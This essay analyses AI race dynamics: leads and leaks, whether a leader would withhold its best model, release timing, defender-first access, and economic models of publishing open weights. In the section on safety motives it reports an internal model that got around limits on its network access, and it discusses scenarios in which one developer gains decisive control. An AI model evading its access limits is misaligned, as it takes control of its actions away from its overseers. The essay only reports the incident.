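Leaks shorten the follower's lag even when nobody publishes on purpose, and how much they shorten it depends on whether they speed up along with research. Suppose two developers each gain about 1,000 ideas a year. Each year the leader makes 100 discoveries that the follower lacks, and half of the ideas in the gap between them leak to the follower. The gap stops growing at 200 ideas, when the 100 that leak each year match the 100 the leader adds. At 1,000 ideas a year, that is a lag of about ten weeks.

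Suppose research becomes ten times faster for both developers. If leaks also become ten times faster, the gap stays at 200 ideas and the lag drops to about a week. If leaks stay at their old pace, the lag drops at first, but it returns to ten weeks as the gap grows towards 2,000 ideas over several years. Slow leaks can protect a lead from the automatic shrinkage, but in this example the leader has to keep its secrets for years to get the full benefit.

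Davidson considers the spread of technology the most serious objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. He notes that OpenAI made its o1 model easier to copy just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved as it used more computing power to answer. He thinks a country would need a large government effort to stop such leaks, because its companies would compete to sell the new technology abroad. He expects a single company to find this easier, since it can more readily refuse any deal that would help its rivals catch up.

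In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how quickly followers could copy a leader's inventions. Kokotajlo held that engineers would need about as long as ever to reverse-engineer a new product, even if the leader was inventing things a hundred times faster than before. Davidson replied that AI able to design new technology so quickly should be able to copy it just as quickly. But Davidson was assuming that both sides had similar AI, while Kokotajlo was assuming that only the leader had superhuman AI.

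Davidson then agreed that a country relying on AI six months behind the leader's could plausibly be too slow at copying during a very fast intelligence explosion. But he said followers might catch up afterwards, if AI progress slowed while the world still needed many years to build new factories and robots. Kokotajlo expected rapid AI progress and this industrial build-out to overlap, so that the leader would already control most of the useful industry. He also argued that spying would become much harder, because no human at the leading developer would still know the important secrets. The leak rate therefore depends partly on the size of the lead, because a follower with good AI can copy quickly but may lose that ability if it falls far behind.

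### Speeding up at the same point

The two identical cars stay three seconds apart because each accelerates in the same way at the same point on the road. A leader with more computing power or better researchers might be like a faster car. Suppose two projects start with the same stock of ideas, and the leader doubles its stock every six months while the follower takes a year. After two years the leader has doubled its stock four times. The follower will need four years to do the same, so it is already two years behind.

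The lag therefore does not necessarily grow just because AI speeds up the leader's research. If the follower gets the same speed-up when it reaches the same level of AI, the lag stays the same. It grows only if the leader has some further advantage that the follower still lacks at that point.

The model also treats all ideas as interchangeable. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review expected different projects to pursue different capabilities, and progress to speed up in bursts whenever one of them opened a new line of work. If so, one developer could be years ahead in robotics and behind in weapons design, and a single number for its lead would not show this.

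### How much of a lead is enough

Kokotajlo still thought that the faster progress gets, the shorter a lead needs to be to be decisive. In the 2025 discussion he estimated that a six-month lead at a hundred times the normal speed would be worth about fifty years of military progress. Four years earlier, when a commenter suggested that the ability to take over might depend on a lead in ideas rather than time, he had answered "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". He thought one could test this by checking whether the lead needed, in years, had fallen in step with the rise in ideas produced per year.

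Davidson, writing for Forethought, estimates the necessary lead without military history by asking how long a company with a monopoly on frontier AI would need to outgrow the rest of the world. He takes this to require more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, and puts the rest of the world's stock at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months.

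Davidson estimated one doubling a year for the period just after AI can do all human work. At that rate, the same growth would take nine years. He later added that the company might have far more capable AI by then, which makes faster doubling more plausible. He still considers the outcome unlikely for a company.

This calculation weakens the claim that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion to the speed of research. If discoveries come a hundred times faster but factories take almost as long to build as before, a company that has to outproduce the world still needs a lead of years. The company in Kokotajlo's argument would not have to outproduce anyone if it could gain control of a government, so the speed of persuasion and lobbying may matter more to his case than the speed of construction.

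### Where open-weight models fit in

An open-weight release adds to the public pool, which the leader can also use. In the example with nine rivals, suppose one of them publishes its whole hoard of 20 ideas. If these are new to everyone else, the leader goes from 260 ideas to 280 and the other eight rivals go from 200 to 220. The publisher stays at 200, so its gap to the leader grows from 60 ideas to 80, while the other rivals remain 60 behind.

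But if the leader had already made the same discoveries in private, it gains nothing from the release and stays at 260, while the eight rivals rise to 220 and cut the gap to 40. A leader that is far ahead has probably already discovered much of what followers publish, so releases should help it less the further ahead it is.

Releasing a model's weights also differs from publishing an idea. Without the training data and methods, the weights give others a finished tool but not a full explanation of how to build it. A leader with a better model has little use for the tool, but followers can run it to speed up their own research or to work out how the leader's products were made. Followers with enough hardware need never be further behind than the best open model. Releasing weights therefore tends to narrow the gap, whereas publishing a training method might help the leader as much as anyone.

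If developers stopped publishing their models and methods altogether, the leader would slow down too. In Kokotajlo's second case, the leader gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from public research, and without them it would progress at a tenth of the speed. But the follower would slow down even more, from 295 ideas a year to 25, and the 90-idea gap between them would go from a lag of less than four months to one of more than three and a half years.

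## Why would a leader keep its best model to itself, and what would that cost?

A leader that keeps its discoveries to itself may widen its lead, as in Kokotajlo's model, but it also gives up revenue from sales. In 2023, a commenter on an online forum predicted that leading developers would stop releasing their best models around late 2024. The commenter reasoned that once a model's work is worth more than the cost of running the model, a company does best to keep all of that work for itself. Another commenter objected that customers would pay for work that valuable.

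The objection is good, because selling a model doesn't stop its developer from using it. Suppose a task costs $4 to run and the result is worth $10. The company makes $6 by running the task for itself. If it also runs a similar task for a customer who pays $8, it makes another $4. It has to choose between the two only if it lacks the computing power for both, or if the customer is a rival who will use the result to catch up.

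### When withholding pays

Withholding a model frees computing power for in-house work and denies rivals a useful tool. In return, the leader loses sales revenue and whatever that revenue would have helped it achieve, such as a better next model. Withholding pays when

*P* + *H* > *R* + *I*

Here *P* is the value of the extra in-house use and *H* is the harm the leader avoids by not strengthening its rivals. *R* is the revenue it loses, minus the cost of running the model for customers, and *I* is the further gain it would have made by investing that revenue.

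A leader that withholds its best model can still sell an older one, so it loses only part of its revenue. Suppose the best model would bring in $30 billion a year, and last year's model, which is still better than any competitor's, would bring in $22 billion. Withholding the new model would then cost the leader $8 billion a year.

Now suppose a rival keeps selling a model almost as good as the leader's best. If the leader sold only its old model, most customers would switch to the rival, and the leader could earn only $5 billion instead of $25 billion, so withholding the best model now costs $20 billion. Withholding also does less to hold back other followers, because they can buy a similar tool from the rival. In the table, each dollar the leader invests brings a further gain of 25 cents.

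| Billions of dollars a year | Leader alone at the top | Leader with a near-equal rival |
|---|---|---|
| Extra in-house use (*P*) | 6 | 6 |
| Harm avoided (*H*) | 10 | 2 |
| **Gain from withholding** | **16** | **8** |
| Revenue lost (*R*) | 8 | 20 |
| Further gain from investing it (*I*) | 2 | 5 |
| **Cost of withholding** | **10** | **25** |

The leader without a rival gains $6 billion by withholding its best model, while the leader with a rival loses $17 billion. The argument that one developer will dominate therefore risks assuming its conclusion, because it relies on secrecy to explain how a leader leaves its rivals behind, when secrecy is most profitable for a leader that already has no close rivals.

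The argument avoids this circularity if in-house use becomes valuable enough while rivals are still close. In the table, that means more than $23 billion a year instead of $6 billion. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, expect something like this as AI takes over more of AI research. They argue that a company with a system that speeds up research has every reason to guard it, since competitors could use it to catch up.

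Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues, by contrast, that a developer with a long lead should sell access to its models at a high markup. A developer with a narrow lead might do better to keep its best model to itself and sell only products built with it, because competitors using older models couldn't match those products.

The disagreement is about prices. A close rival makes customers more likely to leave, but it also forces prices down, so each customer is worth less. If competition cut the leader's lost revenue from $20 billion to $5 billion, withholding would cost a total of $6.25 billion, less than the $8 billion gain. The leader's model would still have to be good enough to give its products an edge over those that competitors can build with the rival's model.

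### How much revenue is at stake

Anthropic's accounts suggest that giving up its customers would be expensive. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, the company's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. It took in another $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Most of this revenue comes from customers who pay based on how much they use its models.

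The same prospectus gives some support to Kokotajlo's view that investors will fund a developer through years of losses. Investors paid most of Anthropic's operating costs in 2025, when revenue covered only about 36 per cent of them and the operating loss was $8.06 billion. In the first half of 2026, revenue covered about 96 per cent and the loss was $693 million. A developer that stopped selling would save the cost of serving customers, but it would have to fund its research some other way.

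Investors could supply some of that. Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before the company went public in November. The offering would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, equal to ten or eleven months of sales at the third-quarter rate.

People who buy the shares presumably expect those sales to continue, but they have little power to require it. Under the structure described in the filing, the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. It therefore has more freedom than an ordinary company to hold a model back, though it would still need investors'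 goodwill to raise money again.

### Other reasons to withhold or release

A developer might withhold a model because it fears that criminals would misuse it, or that a foreign government would steal it. Secrecy is a weak defence against theft, however, because selling access to a closed model doesn't hand over its weights, and weights kept in-house can still be stolen. Delaney and Acharya cite a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. They add that a government hoping to reach the frontier, rather than follow months behind it, would have to steal a model before its release. A thief therefore stands to gain more the longer a developer withholds its best model.

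Delaney and Acharya warn that securing a model with completely isolated networks could also slow research and put off recruits used to Silicon Valley's open culture.

Regulation can encourage secrecy if it applies only once a developer releases a model. China, for example, requires generative AI services to pass a security assessment before deployment. A company's own policy can have the same effect. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a critical forum post, quotes an Anthropic rule requiring the company to publish a discussion of the risks if it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. Keeping such a model in-house doesn't trigger that rule.

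Releasing a model, on the other hand, lets the developer see how it behaves with many kinds of users. Staff who work with a model every day may find its faults in programming and research but miss how strangers would misuse it. Releasing it to a few outsiders first is a compromise, though a rival can make that harder too.

### How a rival brings the release forward

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, Qi (2026) analyzes a game in which two developers each decide when to release an AI model. In this game, a model improves with time, but more and more slowly, and income is worth less the later it arrives. The first developer to release gets a larger share of the market.

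In Qi's example, a model's quality after *t* periods is 1 − e^(−*t*), where 1 is the maximum, and income loses about a tenth of its value for each period it is delayed. A developer with no competitor releases its model after 2.40 periods, at 91 per cent of maximum quality, because waiting longer would lose more value through delay than it would add through improvement.

Suppose there are two developers, and the first to release gets 70 per cent of the market while the other gets 30 per cent. If both planned to release after 2.40 periods, either could gain by releasing slightly earlier, and the other would then have a reason to release earlier still. The planned release stops moving earlier at 0.38 periods, when quality is only 32 per cent of the maximum, because 70 per cent of the market with a poor model is then worth the same as 30 per cent with a good model later.

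Qi's numbers don't support his conclusion that both developers release at 0.38. If both did, each would have half the market and earn 0.15, but either could earn 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 instead. It is more plausible that one releases early and the other late. Competition still makes the first release earlier, and by Qi's formula a third developer would make it earlier still, at about 0.17.

The result fits the comparison in the table, since a developer without competitors loses the least by waiting. But in Qi's model a developer earns nothing until it releases, so its only choice is when to release. If it could also earn money by using its AI in-house, waiting would cost less, and with enough of that income it might never release.

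Qi also argues that if a follower gives its model away, the leader will release sooner, to profit before prices fall. He expects a strong first-mover advantage to shorten limited trial releases too, because the leader gives up more of the market with every month it restricts access.

He predicts that competitors will release their models at about the same time, and points to November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released frontier models between the 12th and the 24th. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists another cluster of releases, with new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November. Competitive pressure is a plausible cause, but developers with similar chips and methods might also finish their models at similar times.

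### Giving defenders access first

A developer can also choose who gets a model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for models that can find weaknesses in software, which attackers can use to break into systems and defenders can fix. The paper treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond. The AI developer moves first and can release the model to everyone, give it to defenders alone for a set number of weeks, or withhold it from both sides.

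The defender and the attacker then race. The defender has to find a weakness, write a repair, test it and send it out. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the weakness and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from a repair the defender has already sent out. In each one-week round, each side attempts one step, and the AI model it uses determines its chance of success.

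Nobody can measure those chances directly, so Landolt and colleagues had five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different security specialist, estimate them from published test results. The estimated weekly chance of writing a working exploit was 14 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26 per cent with Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model that Anthropic announced in April 2026.

A step with a 26 per cent chance of success each week takes about 3.8 weeks on average (1 divided by 0.26). Adding up the steps for a single weakness shows why the order of access matters. The table leaves out attacks that start from a finished repair.

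| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender sends out a repair after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Releasing the model to everyone speeds up both the attacker and the defender, but the attacker has fewer steps and still finishes first. The defender usually finishes the repair first only when it alone has the new model.

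The developer's payoff in the game is defenders' welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay. For Mythos Preview, the best choice was to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. This made defenders 3.48 units better off than a public release would, with a delay penalty of 1.2 units. One unit is the damage done by a week of attacks on a completely unrepaired system.

To test the result, Landolt and colleagues varied the panel's estimates at random, 150 times for each of four successive model releases. Giving defenders access first was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of the draws for each release, with the highest share for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

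These percentages show that the result doesn't depend on the panel's exact estimates of capability. They are a much weaker test of the cost of delay, which the authors set at a level where a limited head start was already the best choice. If each week of delay cost four times as much, a 24-week head start would cost 4.8, more than defenders gain from it, and the developer would have to shorten or drop it. A competitor about to release a similar model could easily raise the cost that much, but the game has no competing developer.

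In the game, the developer also gains nothing from using its own model, so withholding it from everyone can hardly be the best strategy. The paper makes a good case for staggering access to a dangerous model, but it doesn't test whether a leader would gain by keeping one to itself.

### What developers held back in 2026

Anthropic had already tried something similar with Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 but shared only with invited organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences. Fortune (2026) called it the first model that Anthropic had publicly judged too risky to release, and compared the decision with OpenAI's in 2019 to withhold GPT-2 at first, for fear that people would use it to write convincing fake text. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 weaknesses in its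 Firefox browser.

The restriction lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, its first public Mythos-class model, and its head of product management told Fortune that the company was now more confident in its safety guardrails.

Two months later, Anthropic's risk report described an internal system called Model 2. Axios reported that the company did not plan to release it (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic described the system as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026), and SiliconANGLE reported that the company's staff used it heavily.

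Model 2 is the closest of these cases to the hoarding that the 2023 forecast described, because Anthropic used the model without selling it. But it was a smaller advance than Mythos Preview, and a company may decide that a modest improvement isn't worth preparing for sale when a better model is coming.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities. Later that month it cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

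The release of GPT-6.2 Astra is some evidence against the theory that developers will keep models that speed up AI research to themselves. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is the first model OpenAI has released that the company rates "High" for AI self-improvement. If that ability made a model too valuable to share, we would expect OpenAI to have kept this one. But OpenAI may have a better model that it hasn't released.

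Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their best models to themselves. More than two dozen unnamed sources told her about unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and about a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some people wanted to stop training new models altogether. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), neither company has announced a general halt to releases.

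The 2023 forecast was therefore partly right. Developers have better models than the ones they sell, and they keep some back for months or permanently. But the forecast was also that no company would gain by releasing a model once the model's work was worth more than it cost to run, and Anthropic's sales grew enormously after models were supposed to have reached that point.

### Safety or advantage?

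The developers mostly cite safety as their reason for holding back these models, and their behaviour gives this some support. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal model got around limits on its network access. A company that withheld models to get ahead would want to use them as much as possible. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

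Anthropic also seems to limit who can buy its newest models more to prevent misuse than to hold rivals back. TecAdmin reports that anyone can buy Fable 5.2, while only organisations Anthropic has verified can buy Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The two cost the same, and a rival that wants help with ordinary programming can buy Fable 5.2.

Commercial motives can still play a part. Fortune suggested that restraint over Mythos Preview might benefit Anthropic in the long run, and the company was reportedly preparing to sell shares at the time. Competition can also weaken restraint. Qi recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind, and that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive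 growth and staggering costs* describes how the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, and how the company then released Opus 5.5 to keep up with OpenAI.

A developer's reason for withholding a model affects how long it is likely to do so. A developer worried about misuse can release the model once its safeguards work, and has less reason to withhold it once a rival sells something equally dangerous. A developer seeking an advantage would keep the model even with perfect safeguards, until selling it became worth more than using it alone. Both could meanwhile use the model to improve their next one, so a leader that withholds purely for safety might extend its lead without meaning to, unless it also restricts its own use.

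OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected the idea of hoarding AI to gain an advantage. A Big Technology article quotes him as saying of AI, "I want to put that in everyone's hands," but warns that financial pressure could change the companies' minds.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing such a change. They can see which models a developer sells, what it charges and, if it has to publish accounts, how much it earns. They usually learn about internal models only if the company describes them or someone leaks the information, as happened with Mythos in March 2026. Even published reports can be incomplete. Anthropic blacked out some passages of its risk report on Mythos Preview and promised to show them to some external reviewers.

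Rising revenue doesn't prove that a developer is selling its best model either. In the first table, the leader without rivals keeps its best model to itself and still earns $22 billion a year from the old one. Better evidence would be the capability gap between the developer's internal and public models, and the share of its computing power it reserves for its own use. If both kept growing after the developer had solved its safety problems, it would more likely be withholding the model for advantage than for safety.

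## When does a rational developer publish its weights?

A leader may do well to keep its best model in-house, but the developers behind it have less revenue to lose by publishing their weights, and their rivals have less to learn from them. Premise 3 of the case for a dominant developer is that none of these trailing developers would gain by giving away a strong model. Economists and computer scientists have built several formal models of this choice, and in each of them a developer can gain by opening its model, at least under some conditions.

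### A race in which developers can open their models

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, present what they believe is the first game-theoretic model of the AI race in which developers choose between open and closed models. Each developer has a position, a number that represents its scientific progress. Opening a model moves its developer forward, because outsiders fix bugs and extend the model, and because the developer gains a good reputation that helps it recruit. Opening the model also moves rivals forward, because they can study it and build on it. A developer's payoff is its own position minus that of its most advanced rival.

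Let *d*ᵢ be developer *i*'s position if everyone stays closed, *g*ᵢ the progress it gains by opening its model, and *s*ᵢⱼ the progress developer *j* gains when *i* opens. The paper sometimes swaps the two indices, but here the first is always the developer that opens its model.

If everyone is closed, *i*'s payoff is

*d*ᵢ − max(*d*ⱼ)

where the maximum is taken over *i*'s rivals. If *i* alone opens its model, its payoff becomes

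*d*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ − max(*d*ⱼ + *s*ᵢⱼ)

Opening therefore pays when

*g*ᵢ > max(*d*ⱼ + *s*ᵢⱼ) − max(*d*ⱼ)

The right-hand side is how far *i*'s release moves the best rival's position forward, even if the release changes which rival is best. If the condition holds for even one developer, universal secrecy is not an equilibrium. The paper prints ≥ instead of >, but a developer that only breaks even has no reason to change its choice.

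### An example with three developers

Suppose developers A, B and C start at positions 10, 7 and 4, and the effects of opening are as follows.

| Who opens | Own gain | Gain for A | Gain for B | Gain for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | – | 1.5 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | – | 1.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | – |

With three developers there are eight possible combinations of open and closed models.

| Open models | Positions of A, B and C | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
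|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 7, 4 | 3 | −3 | −6 |
| A | 11, 8.5, 6 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −5 |
| B | 11.5, 8, 5.5 | 3.5 | −3.5 | −6 |
| **C** | **10.5, 7.8, 5** | **2.7** | **−2.7** | **−5.5** |
| A and B | 12.5, 9.5, 7.5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| A and C | 11.5, 9.3, 7 | 2.2 | −2.2 | −4.5 |
| B and C | 12, 8.8, 6.5 | 3.2 | −3.2 | −5.5 |
| All three | 13, 10.3, 8.5 | 2.7 | −2.7 | −4.5 |

If every developer keeps its weights closed, A would lose by opening, because its lead over B would shrink from 3 points to 2.5. B would lose too, falling from 3 points behind A to 3.5. But C would gain, because it would move forward by 1 point and A by only 0.5, so C opens its model.

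Once C is open, no developer can gain by changing its choice. A's payoff would fall from 2.7 to 2.2 if it opened, and B's would fall from −2.7 to −3.2. C's would return to −6 if it could close its model again. Whatever the others do, opening lowers A's and B's payoffs by half a point each and raises C's by half a point, so the only equilibrium is for C to open while A and B stay closed.

A's release would help C most, by 2 points, but C would still be behind B, so only B's gain of 1.5 counts against A. If A gained 1.8 instead of 1, it would open its model even though C would gain more.

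Mladenovic and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard in general to determine whether a game of this kind has an equilibrium with at least one open developer, so no known method is fast for every large game.

They interpret their condition as a reason for weaker developers to open their models, since a release from far behind should do little for the leaders. This assumption about spillovers is plausible, but it isn't derived from the model. C would still open if it started at 6.9 instead of 4 and the spillovers stayed the same, but it would stay closed if it started at 4 and had an unusual training method that gave A 1.2 points. The decision depends on how much the best rival can learn, which may depend on the follower's originality as much as on how far behind it is.

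### Opening part of a model

Mladenovic and colleagues also analyse a version in which each developer chooses any degree of openness from 0 to 1. A developer that publishes its weights but not its data or training code is partly open.

Suppose that if a developer opened fully, it would gain 1 point, its best rival would rise from 10 to 10.5, and another rival would rise from 9.5 to 11.5. The top rival position would then be 1.5 points higher than before, which is more than the developer would gain, so a developer that had to choose between fully open and fully closed would stay closed.

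But if it opens a third of the way, it gains 0.33 while both rivals reach about 10.17, which puts it 0.17 further ahead of its best rival. Opening further would help the second rival more than the developer, so a third is the best choice. Until the second rival catches up with the first, only the spillover to the first matters. Evidence that no developer would publish everything is therefore not evidence that none would publish weights.

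### How well the payoff fits a race

Mladenovic and colleagues describe their race as winner-takes-all, but a developer in their model gains from narrowing the gap even if it still loses. C opens its weights to be 5.5 points behind instead of 6. If only first place won a prize, A would win it in all eight rows of the table, and B and C would get nothing whether or not they opened their weights. Every row would then be an equilibrium, so the model would no longer predict anything about who opens.

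If luck helped decide the winner, C would have a reason to care about the gap. Suppose each developer's chance of winning is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its position. C's chance is then 0.24 per cent if everyone is closed and 0.38 per cent if C opens its model. If the prize is $100 billion, that difference is worth about $146 million to C, so opening the model would not be worthwhile if it cost more than that.

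C might also care which rival wins if C itself does not. Its release moves B forward by more than A, which cuts A's lead over B from 3 to 2.7. A developer or government with no hope of first place might release a model just to narrow that lead, if it feared a world under A's control. With different spillovers, though, the same release could widen A's lead.

The game-theoretic model leaves out the drawbacks of a release, so C publishes its weights for any gain, however small. In practice, a release takes preparation and safety testing, and the developer gives up sales. The game-theoretic model also assumes that one developer's gain from a release doesn't depend on whether others release too. If C and a similar developer both published their weights, they would probably compete for the same volunteers and attention, and the second release might not be worthwhile. That does little to support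 premise 3, which fails with the first release of a strong model.

Developers in the model also choose only once and know in advance what everyone will gain. Uncertainty about the gains need not change C's choice. If C thought its own gain was equally likely to be 0 or 2, the average would still be 1, and C would still do better on average by opening. But C can't undo a release, so it would have a reason to wait if it could learn more first, perhaps by releasing a smaller model. Timing also matters because rivals can download a model the day it is released, while the benefits of outside contributions may take months to arrive.

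### Making a complementary product cheap

Developers in the race model want only scientific progress. A company can also gain from releasing its weights if it sells something that people use with the AI model, such as cloud computing. Economists call two products complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other, so a company that sells one has a reason to make the other cheap or free.

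Suppose customers will pay up to $10 a month for an AI service that needs both a model and a host. If a closed developer charges $6 for its model, the cloud company that hosts it can charge at most $4. Hosting costs $2 per customer, so the cloud company earns at most $2. If the cloud company trained an equally good model and gave it away, customers could spend the whole $10 on hosting.

But anyone can host an open model, so the price will depend on competing hosts' costs. If the next-cheapest host has costs of $6, the cloud company can charge just under $6 and earn nearly $4, twice as much as before. If the next-cheapest host has costs of $3, the cloud company can earn only about $1. It would then need more than twice as many customers to earn more than before, which is possible because the price of the whole service has fallen from $10 to $3.

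The strategy therefore works best for a company whose other product is hard to copy. It also works better for a company that has to train a strong model for its own products anyway. Such a company would pay for the training either way, so the only downsides of release are the preparation, the lost sales and the help to rivals. A start-up that sells only its model has no complement to make more valuable, although it might build one later.

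Profits of this kind can change the result of the race. In the three-developer example, B loses half a point of progress by opening its model. If the extra hosting profit is worth more to B than that, B opens as well. The same is true of A, so a complement can make even a leader open its best model.

*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) describes a 2025 theory by Leisten in which releasing a model's weights is profitable only if two conditions hold. Complementary services, such as hosting or partnerships with large companies, must earn enough, and the applications that outsiders build on the open model must increase demand for those services.

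Jamison and Yu also try to estimate how much developers gain, using data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and the models' documentation. In their model, a developer chooses how open to be, and other companies then choose which model to build on. The developer uses what it learns from those companies' work to improve its next model, which attracts more companies. This differs from ordinary open-source software such as Linux, where volunteers improve the program itself.

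By their preliminary estimate, the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that developers must expect later generations of models to make up the rest.

However, Jamison and Yu don't observe those later gains. They assume that each developer chose the most profitable degree of openness, adjust the costs to fit the choices in the data, and treat the long-run benefit as whatever would make those choices profitable. If a company had released too much by mistake, this method would count the mistake as an expected future gain. The estimate is good evidence that quick profits don't explain open models, but it can't show that opening them was rational.

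*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) finds that the release of an advanced language model led to more research-related activity, which is more direct evidence that a release produces something of value. In Habibi's theory, a company that releases its model gains because faster progress improves its own applications, but it loses the money it could have made by selling access. The company releases the model only if its quality lead over rivals is below a critical level.

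### An incumbent that might lose its customer

A developer that sells access to its own model may also gain by publishing its weights. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) analyses an incumbent developer that expects competition. The incumbent supplies a deployer, a company that adapts the model into a product, as the code editor Cursor does with models from several developers.

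The game has two periods. In the first, the incumbent chooses a high or a low licence fee and decides how open to be. The deployer then decides how much work to put into adapting the model, and better adaptation leads to more use. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model at the low fee, and the deployer chooses between the two.

Openness makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt, so the deployer uses it more and pays more in fees. But the deployer can also reuse the published tools and information to adapt the entrant's model, which makes leaving the incumbent easier.

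Use of the incumbent's model works in the other direction. The deployer's staff learn how the model behaves, where it fails and how to get the best from it, so they can adapt the next version more cheaply. Xu and colleagues call this a data flywheel, although here the usage doesn't improve the underlying model. If *Q* is the amount of use in the first period, *k* the value of each unit of experience and *η* the incumbent's openness, the deployer stays with the incumbent when

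*kQ* ≥ *η*

The benefit of experience with the incumbent's model must be at least as large as the help that the incumbent's openness gives the entrant.

This leaves the incumbent with three strategies worth considering. Under Harvest, it opens fully, charges the high fee and loses the deployer to the entrant. Under Defend, it also charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, which leads to so much use that it can be quite open and still keep the deployer. The name "Dominate" refers only to keeping this one deployer, not to dominating the market.

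Xu and colleagues illustrate the strategies with an example in which the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and the maximum openness is 1.5. First-period use is then (1 + openness) × (5 − fee) ÷ 2. Their formulas give the following results for three values of *k*.

| Value of experience (*k*) | Best strategy | First-period fee | Openness | First-period use | Incumbent's total profit |
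|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 7.9 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | 9.5 |

Openness falls and then rises as experience becomes more valuable. If experience is worth little, the incumbent can't keep the deployer without giving up too much revenue, so it has no reason to hold anything back. If experience is worth more, secrecy helps keep the deployer, but at 0.20 it is hardly more profitable than Harvest, which would earn 7.8. If experience is worth more still, combining a low fee with a fairly open model is most profitable.

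A government might try to help competitors by requiring the incumbent to open fully. This makes no difference if the incumbent already uses Harvest, and it increases total welfare if the incumbent would otherwise use Defend. It can backfire if the incumbent would otherwise use Dominate, because the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it stops subsidising early use and raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5.

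With *k* at 0.26, first-period use falls from 5.42 to 3.13. In the second period the deployer switches to the entrant, whose model is now easier to adapt, and use rises from 13.55 to 14.06. Total welfare, the sum of users' benefit and all the companies' profits, falls by about 3 per cent. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

In this example, the same requirement lowers welfare only if *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the range that Xu and colleagues study. At *k* = 0.25, it raises welfare by about 6 per cent. The trap can also disappear if the deployer's experience is useful with the entrant's model, which seems likely where companies use standard software that lets them switch between models easily.

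The model has some limitations as a test of premise 3. Its measure of openness includes documentation and tools as well as weights, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the weights are public. The incumbent in the model can also charge the same fee however open it is, which is realistic only if deployers would rather pay the developer for hosting than run the weights elsewhere. Xu and colleagues give the example of Alibaba, which publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges for hosting them.

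They also assume that the two models are about equally capable. A leader far ahead of the entrant could keep its customers without relying on their experience, at any degree of openness that preserved its lead. It might still prefer to stay closed, since open weights would give the entrant the capability it lacks.

In another version, the incumbent and the deployer merge. The merged company opens its model fully, because it pays itself no licence fee and its product can't switch to the entrant's model. It resembles a company that profits from a complement. But this version leaves out competing products that could use the same open model, and that competition might be the company's main reason for secrecy.

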